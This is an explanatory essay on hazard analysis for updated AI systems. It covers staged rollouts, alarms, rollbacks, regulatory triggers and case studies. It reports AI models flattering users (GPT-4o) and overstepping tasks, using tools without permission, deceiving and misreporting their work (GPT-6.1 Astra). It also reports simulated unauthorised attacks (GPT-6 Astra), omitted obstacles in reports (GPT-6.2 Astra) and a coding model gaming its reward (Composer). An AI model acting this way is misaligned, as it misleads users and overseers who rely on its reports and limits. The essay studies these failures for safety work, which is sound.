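The pharmacy might give version 8 to 1 per cent of its customers, then to 10, 50 and 100 per cent. Its software should pick these customers at random and keep them on version 8. Everyone else uses version 7 over the same days, so a flu outbreak would affect both groups and the team could still compare them.

Companies often release an update first to selected users rather than a random sample. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model would go to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Selected users may give better feedback, but they probably ask different questions from everyone else, so finding few problems in the first stage is weaker evidence of safety than it would be with a random sample.

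### What a small stage can detect

Suppose a much larger service handles a million conversations a day, and its new version gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 50,000. In a 1 per cent stage, the new version has 10,000 conversations a day, or 50,000 in five days. The chance that at least one of them contains the failure is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

In more than a third of such rollouts, the stage would therefore end without any cases. To raise the chance of seeing at least one case to 95 per cent, the stage would have to last 15 days. A company that updates its model every two weeks would have replaced that version by then, and some companies, such as the code-editor maker Cursor, update far more often.

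Somebody also has to notice a failure, and customers and automatic monitors may both miss it. The last column of the table applies if the company notices one failure in ten.

| Five-day stage | Conversations with the new version | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 50,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 10 per cent | 500,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
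| 50 per cent | 2,500,000 | 50 | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 100 per cent | 5,000,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% |

If the company notices one failure in ten, an average of about ten will happen before it learns of the problem, whatever the size of the stage. A small stage only makes them happen more slowly. It helps more afterwards, while the company works out what went wrong and what to do. If that takes four days, the new version will fail about 80 more times at full release, but less than once on average in a 1 per cent stage.

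The pharmacy can learn very little about its rarest hazards from a staged release, because it has only about 400 conversations a fortnight about conflicting medicines. Even if version 8 made errors in them at ten times the tolerable rate of 1 in 5,200, the chance of at least one error in a fortnight of full release would be only 54 per cent. The pharmacy would do better to have a pharmacist read all 400 replies.

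### Alarms

For the worst hazards, a single confirmed case should stop the rollout. If version 8 tells one customer that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the team should not wait for enough cases to be statistically convincing.

More common problems need an alarm threshold. Suppose automatic graders flag about two needless refusals a day when version 7 serves a group as large as the first stage. Some days will have four or five by chance. If the counts vary at random, an alarm that goes off at six or more will do so on about 1.7 per cent of days when nothing has changed. If version 8 needlessly refuses three times as often, the alarm will go off on about 55 per cent of days and have an 80 per cent chance of going off within two days.

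These alarms work only for behaviour that the graders recognise, so the pharmacy also needs a way to find problems they miss. Pharmacists who take over a chat can report any bad advice the model has already given, and someone can read a random sample of replies each day. Customer ratings are a poor substitute because customers can miss errors and may like an answer that is bad for them.

### The rollback plan

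To go back to version 7, the pharmacy has to restore the model's weights and the standing instructions, filters and tool settings it used with that version, because it may have changed those settings and instructions to suit version 8. The team should practise the switch in advance and decide who may order it outside working hours.

A rollback changes only future replies. It doesn't undo emails already sent, and a customer who has already crushed a slow-release tablet still needs a warning, so the plan should include finding and contacting the people who received bad advice. The team also has to keep version 8's conversations out of version 9's training data, or version 9 could pick up version 8's faults.

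Reverting may also bring back any problems that version 8 had fixed. Sometimes the company will prefer to switch off one feature, add a temporary instruction, or release a corrected version. Tesla did several of these at once in response to false braking in its cars in 2021.

### GPT-4o and user ratings

OpenAI used both a stopgap and a rollback in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, too eager to please. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

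Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and had changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Customers knew much less than OpenAI about what had changed, because the company expected the update to be subtle, did not announce it and put little about it in the release notes.

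An analyst who read about the new reward could reasonably have predicted flattery, though the risk is more obvious in hindsight. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

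The tests that OpenAI did run generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence of safety, because the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test counted those ratings among its measures. A model that had learned to flatter people would have done well in both the training and the test.

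Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these concerns, despite its good metrics. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but only if OpenAI had been monitoring something other than user approval.

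OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even if those concerns come from human impressions and the A/B results look good. It also concluded that no launch is really small. This conclusion makes sense for hazard analysis too, because the team had checked its changes separately and the problem seems to have come from combining them.

### Waymo and the school buses

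American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

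Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The 20 August software release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and moved off. Nobody had changed the feature to make it do this. Dronology's developers had a similar problem when a plan to launch drones from a boat made an old landing command dangerous.

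| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations |
| October | Waymo analyses a rise in such events, identifies the cause and develops a fix |
| 30 October | Safety committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
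| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

No collision resulted. The first known case came about a week after broad deployment and more than a month after the initial release. A fault that appears only in rare situations is likely to show up late like this if few cars have the new software at first, although earlier cases may have gone unnoticed.

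Waymo took 38 days from the first case to decide on a fix, and another 18 to install it everywhere. Individual events probably looked like isolated mistakes until their rate rose. Installing the fix in stages guarded against a new fault in the fix, but left some cars with the original fault for up to 12 days longer.

In principle, ordinary change impact analysis could have caught this. With a trace link from the prediction method to the feature for priority vehicles, engineers would have known to recheck that feature near school buses. But a driverless car presumably uses its predictions in almost every decision, so the same analysis might have marked most of the car's behaviour for rechecking. Waymo does not describe its hazard analysis or the tests it ran before the August release.

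The company also does not state whether it changed the learned weights of a neural network, ordinary code or both. The case is good evidence that an update can make an unchanged feature dangerous, but the danger may not have been a side effect of retraining.

The hazard could also still occur in other ways after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

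Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board is still investigating this and similar incidents, including one two days later. This account illustrates why STPA includes people in its control diagrams. A team that closed the hazard in November because the prediction fault was gone would have missed the remote assistant's part in it.

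### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update due in October. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Internal testing had shown that the model missed the company's safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

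OpenAI's account comes mainly from what Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told journalists. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond its tasks without checking back for instructions. Gangwar adds that it misreported what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services without permission. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested how well it stayed within its authorised scope and how well it reported its actions.

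OpenAI had already listed both hazards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users. The company had also drawn on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to build a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed this test or a similar one, the Hugging Face incident helped OpenAI catch a regression before release.

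That would be the best outcome of the cases here, but the public accounts omit GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the size of the decline. They also don't specify whether OpenAI fine-tuned the released GPT-6 Astra further or trained a separate version from an earlier checkpoint, what data and rewards it used, or whether anyone predicted the problem. Training a model to work longer without help might well teach it to stop asking for permission, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

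Good results on OpenAI's tests do not prove that a model is safe. GPT-6 Astra scored a perfect 0 per cent on overstepping, but the UK AI Security Institute published less favourable results on the day Astra 6.1 was cancelled. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the institute ran simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

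It is also hard to tell what standard OpenAI requires a model to meet before release. The day after the cancellation, the company launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) compares it to Astra. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although this model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, but nobody outside the company can check without its scores.

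Jackson welcomes OpenAI's decision to cancel the model but objects that the company should not be making such decisions alone. OpenAI cancelled it a day before its annual developer conference, and some users threatened to switch to a competitor. The company made a costly decision this time, but it or a rival under more pressure might not next time. The same problem exists on a smaller scale in any company where the people who want to release an update also decide whether it is safe.

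### Comparing the cases

| | GPT-4o | Waymo | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company recorded | A new reward from user ratings, with other changes | A new method of predicting other road users | Not public |
| What it foresaw | Sycophancy as a general risk | Not public | Overstepping and deception as general risks |
| What tests showed before release | Good scores and A/B results, and some uneasy testers | Not public | Worse scores on both risks |
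| Who noticed | Some testers in part, then users and staff | Waymo's monitoring, after broad release | OpenAI's safety testers |

OpenAI had tests for GPT-6.1 Astra's faults but none for GPT-4o's, which is the clearest difference between the two cases. Its staff knew about both hazards. Turning a known hazard into a test that can block a release therefore seems to matter more than listing it, although two cases can't establish this, and OpenAI also changed much else in those 17 months.

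No public account describes anyone identifying the hazard as a possible effect of that particular update before testing it. Someone could most plausibly have done so with GPT-4o, because the new reward was a clue to the problem. With Waymo, an analyst would have had to connect a general change in prediction with one unusual situation on the road.

Field monitoring caught the fault in both cases where it reached the public, but much faster for GPT-4o, because huge numbers of people were using ChatGPT and extreme flattery is easy to recognise. A rare error about medicines would be more like the school-bus fault, but without police citations to reveal it.

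### Successes and failures that nobody published

These cases are public because US rules require vehicle manufacturers to report safety defects, millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery, and a newspaper reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it. Most updates attract no such attention, so we can't use the public cases to estimate how often analysis and testing succeed.

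Imagine two companies that each produce 100 harmful updates. The first company's tests stop 90 of them, and users notice 5 of the 10 that get through. The second company's tests stop 5, and users notice 5 of the other 95. If neither company publishes what its tests stopped, both will have five known failures, even though the first company's tests stopped far more harmful updates.

Counting unpublished successes could therefore make pre-release work, especially hazard analysis, look considerably better than it does here. If an analyst at OpenAI had objected to the user-rating reward and the company had dropped it, there would have been no bad checkpoint to test and no incident to report. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year, but does not say how many proposals and checkpoints it rejected.

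Unpublished failures would have the opposite effect, and would particularly weaken the case for relying on field monitoring. The known failures are all ones that somebody eventually noticed, so a model that gives slightly worse medical advice to a few people each day may never be among them. Companies could correct part of this bias by publishing how many candidate updates they tested, how many they stopped and at which step, but they can't count the failures they never noticed.

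## How often to analyse, and when to start afresh

Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. At that pace, Cursor could release 67 versions in a two-week sprint, and a hazard analysis that took four weeks would describe a model 134 versions out of date.

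### Cursor's five-hour loop

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the model's weights accordingly.
4. Run the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including the company's CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, release the checkpoint and start again.

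There is a technical reason to update quickly. The rewards are noisy, and training on them works best with data from the version being trained. Older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Slowing the loop down to leave time for safety work would therefore make training less effective.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Both results measure usefulness. If the training rewards are based on the same user reactions, a good result is weak evidence of safety, as it was in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

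Composer learned to exploit its reward at least twice. The first case involved tool calls, the commands that the model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. A model with a 40 per cent chance of success can expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points if it tries, but 0 if it sends an invalid call and Cursor discards the example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

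In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and Composer learned to avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question and writing no code. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the broken tool calls, and they do not say that the pre-release tests caught either problem.

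They argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users have work to finish and will react badly. This is plausible for a programmer waiting for an edit that never comes, but much less so for a pharmacy customer who gets a confident wrong answer and leaves satisfied.

An analyst could probably have predicted both exploits without looking at any checkpoint, by asking when the model would score better for avoiding a task than for attempting it. The answer depends on the reward, which stays the same over many versions, so a company with a very fast loop can analyse the loop once and repeat the analysis whenever it changes the reward or how it selects data. Somebody still has to examine the versions themselves for side effects that have no visible connection to the reward.

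### Hazard analysis by language model

The other way to keep up is to make the analysis faster. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars have worked on this under the name DevSafeOps, a continuous cycle of development and operation that includes safety work.

*Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes their first design. An engineer supplies a description of a vehicle function, and a program uses it in a series of prompts to GPT-4. The model lists the ways the function could malfunction, then generates 20 road layouts. The program pairs each malfunction with each layout, and the model expands the pairs into hazardous events, rates their severity, explains each rating, and writes a safety goal for every event that could hurt someone. A last prompt picks 20 representative events for people to review, and nobody intervenes before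 then. The prompts cover severity but not exposure or controllability, so the result is not a full HARA.

The researchers tried the design on a function that swerves to avoid a collision, which they chose because little about it was public. In an earlier trial with no description or instructions, GPT-4 had produced sensible hazards for ordinary emergency braking but got the swerving function wrong. A test on a well-documented function may show only that the model's training data included somebody else's analysis of it.

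Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, then gave the 20 events to nine safety experts from three companies without telling them that an AI had done the work. The experts, who each had at least five years' experience, returned 71 comments. In its reasoning about the severity of one event, the model described a truck approaching from the left as "a large stationary object". Another event had a medium severity rating although the car might have been travelling at 130 km/h. One reviewer asked whether the analysis had covered sharp turns, and several found that safety goals repeated each other, which happened because the model had written each goal in a separate conversation.

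On average, the experts thought the analysis met most of the criteria in most rows. But two of them gave the lowest possible score for identifying all the relevant hazardous events, and two did so for describing the events correctly. The criterion that every harmful event has a safety goal was among the best-scoring because ordinary code checked for this automatically.

The pipeline took less than a day, not counting human review, whereas practitioners said a standard analysis takes several weeks to months. The researchers did not measure the total time with review included. In a later trial, four engineers at a carmaker used an improved version on one of their own functions. They found the safety goals well structured but some irrelevant. The researchers decided against having the model filter out the irrelevant goals because it might discard good ones, so engineers have to read them all.

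Models newer than GPT-4 also have serious weaknesses. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases that certified engineers had analysed in real car projects. Every case involved unintended acceleration or drive force. The models were very good at naming the people at risk, but did badly on risk ratings and on the chain of events from malfunction to accident. The best score for the chain of events was 0.200 out of 1. The best score for the final ASIL was 0.261, on a measure that weights rare and common ratings equally.

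The direction of the models' errors matters more than their overall score. When the correct rating was A, B or C, the models gave the lowest rating, "quality management", in 14.9 per cent of cases. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, that share rose to 41.0 per cent. A reviewer reassured by the written reasoning would have been misled. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, which may do better, but a company should check that on its own cases before relying on them.

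Nouri (2026) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, that such a system may serve as a teammate whose work people must verify, but cannot be relied on alone. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it means that human review limits how quickly analyses can be completed. No group of experts can review 67 analyses in a fortnight.

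### Faster analysis and better information

Even a perfect, instant analysis would not solve the main problem with fine-tuning, because the Chalmers pipeline starts from a description of the function, and the pharmacy's description is the same for versions 7 and 8. If the company ran the pipeline for both, the two lists of hazards might still differ, because a language model's output varies from run to run. An analyst could easily mistake that variation for a real difference between the versions.

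The same is true of older forms of automation. Zeller (2021), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps*, describes a system in which each component has its own small fault tree, a diagram of how incoming and internal failures lead to outgoing ones. Software joins the trees according to the system's design, then rebuilds and reruns the analysis whenever engineers change that design. This would work well for a braking system with a new sensor, but in the pharmacy's diagram the assistant would be one box with an outgoing failure called "wrong answer", and fine-tuning would not alter it. Zeller also assumes people have already done the hazard and risk assessment by hand.

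Nouri sees a related difficulty in cars that rely on one large learned model. Much of the complexity that used to be in the software's architecture, where engineers could trace causes and effects, is now inside the model, so methods such as FMEA become hard to apply. He leaves preventing regressions during continuous model updates to future research.

Speed becomes useful once there is something new to analyse. The comparison of past conversations might show that version 8 asks fewer questions before it recommends a medicine. Given that finding and the existing hazard analysis, a language model could propose twenty situations in which the change would matter, such as when a customer is pregnant or already takes a blood thinner. A pharmacist could review those in an hour. Nobody in the Chalmers studies tried this, but it uses language models to produce candidates, which they do well, and leaves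 the risk ratings to people.

The time needed to collect evidence about a version can also limit how often to release one, and for a product like the pharmacy's assistant, it should determine the schedule. The assistant has about 10,400 conversations a year in which a customer's medicines conflict. If the company released a new version every five hours, each would have about six of these conversations before being replaced, so the company would learn almost nothing from live use about its worst hazard.

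### Existing rules for a new analysis

Regulators, standards bodies and AI companies have all had to decide which changes are big enough to need a new assessment, and they have chosen very different criteria.

Under ISO 26262, before anyone makes a requested change, engineers analyse its impact on safety and authorised people accept, reject or postpone it. The companion document ISO/PAS 8800 adds retraining as a reason for new approval. UN Regulation 156, which covers vehicle software updates in many countries, requires manufacturers to assess whether each update affects a system that the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval. The certificate for the manufacturer's update process also expires after at most three years.

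The EU's AI Act has one rule for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. The Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on applying the term, which were still in development in June, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). For most high-risk systems, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

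The pharmacy's assistant may not be high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas affected by the new date, which include biometrics, education, employment and essential services. Advice about medicines does not obviously belong to any of them, although medical-device law could still bring the assistant under the Act.

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model and take on the provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, and that the compute threshold is a proxy for this. The threshold doesn't apply when the original provider fine-tunes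 its own model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the result remains part of the same model's life cycle and is never a new model. The provider's existing duties continue to apply.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission. Other updates need a new submission if they could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if they make a major change to its intended use.

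AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers an incremental update if the model's capabilities rise unexpectedly.

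| Rule | What triggers new work | Who decides | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | A change request with an effect on safety | Authorised people in the company | Design |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approved system; expiry of the process certificate | Manufacturer, then the approval authority | Design, elapsed time |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Provider first, subject to the authorities | Purpose, partly measured behaviour |
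| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Another company uses over a third of the original compute | The company making the change, subject to the Commission | Compute |
| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | Manufacturer, within limits the FDA has approved | Purpose, design, measured behaviour |
| Anthropic (October 2024) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | The company | Compute, elapsed time |
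| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | The company | Compute, elapsed time |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | An unexpected rise in capability, among other changes | The company | Measured behaviour, design |

### How a small update passes under the thresholds

Compute is a poor guide to how much an update changes a model's behaviour. If the pharmacy's original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and each batch of transcripts contains 10 million, one pass through a batch takes about 1/1,500,000 of the original compute, because compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens when the model's size stays the same. Even if the law added the updates together, the chain would need about 500,000 of them to reach one-third of the original compute, which would take about 19,000 years at one update a fortnight.

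Yet fine-tuning on 5,400 examples of insecure code was enough to make DeepSeek-V3.1 describe confronting someone with a gun. The threshold was designed to determine who must document a general-purpose model, not to detect changes like this one, so a company would be making a serious mistake if it assumed that any update below the threshold was too small to matter.

A change of purpose is no better as a trigger for a fresh analysis. Version 8 has the same purpose as version 7, and the GPT-4o update that flattered people had the same purpose as the version before it. Triggering on a change of design would cover new tools and sensors, but fine-tuning doesn't change the design unless the company counts the training data and reward as part of it.

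The EU's test for high-risk systems and the FDA's plans come closer, because both can depend on what the updated system does. If fine-tuning made a high-risk system so inaccurate that it no longer met the Act's requirements, and the provider had not planned for this, the change would be a substantial modification even if unintended. The provider would have to measure the loss of accuracy to know. An FDA plan approved in advance can also miss dangers that the maker did not agree to measure. For example, an update could pass all the plan's tests for recognising drug interactions but give new and dangerous advice about crushing tablets.

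Elapsed time is the crudest trigger, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it can catch drift that no single update reveals. The amount of drift depends on the number of updates as well as the number of months, and six months of Composer could mean almost 900 versions.

### A proposed rule for the pharmacy

The pharmacy needs a combination of triggers because no single one is enough. The following rule is a proposal that no company or regulator has adopted, and its numbers are based on judgment.

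| Trigger | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Any update | Tests every listed hazard against the reference version and the last approved one, and compares replies to past conversations |
| A difference that bears on a listed hazard, or a new source of transcripts | Reopens that part of the hazard analysis before release |
| A new purpose, group of users, tool, permission, base model or kind of reward | Carries out a full re-analysis before release |
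| A severe hazard above its tolerable rate, or clearly more frequent than in the reference version | Blocks the release, and carries out a full re-analysis if it cannot find the cause |
| Two severe behaviours within six months that were missing from the hazard list | Carries out a full re-analysis, because the list is evidently incomplete |
| Twelve months or 26 updates since the last full analysis, whichever comes first | Carries out a full re-analysis with at least one new analyst |

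A pharmacist and a safety engineer from outside the model team would decide whether a trigger applies. If they waived one, they would have to write down why.

Under this rule, the team would reopen the hazard of unsafe combinations because version 8 asks fewer questions. Version 8's advice about crushing slow-release tablets is severe and nobody had listed it, so the team would add it as a new hazard, hold back the release until it had fixed the advice, and start counting such discoveries. If it made a second one before the six months were up, it would start the analysis afresh.

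The last trigger is worthwhile even though repeating an analysis of an unchanged system tends to produce the same list. After a year, the team can draw on new complaints, other companies' incidents and new research, and a new analyst won't share all the old assumptions. The limit of 26 updates matters if the pharmacy starts updating more often. On Cursor's five-hour schedule, it would reach the limit in less than six days, so the limit in effect rules out that schedule for this product. That seems right for an assistant that gives advice about medicines, but it would be far too strict for one that suggests the wording of emails.

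The rule also gives teams a reason to search less, because a team that finds fewer unlisted behaviours will face fewer full re-analyses. Better numbers would not remove this flaw. The company can reduce the temptation by setting the amount of searching for each update in advance, for example 20,000 replayed conversations and two days of a pharmacist's time, and by having someone outside the model team check that it was done.
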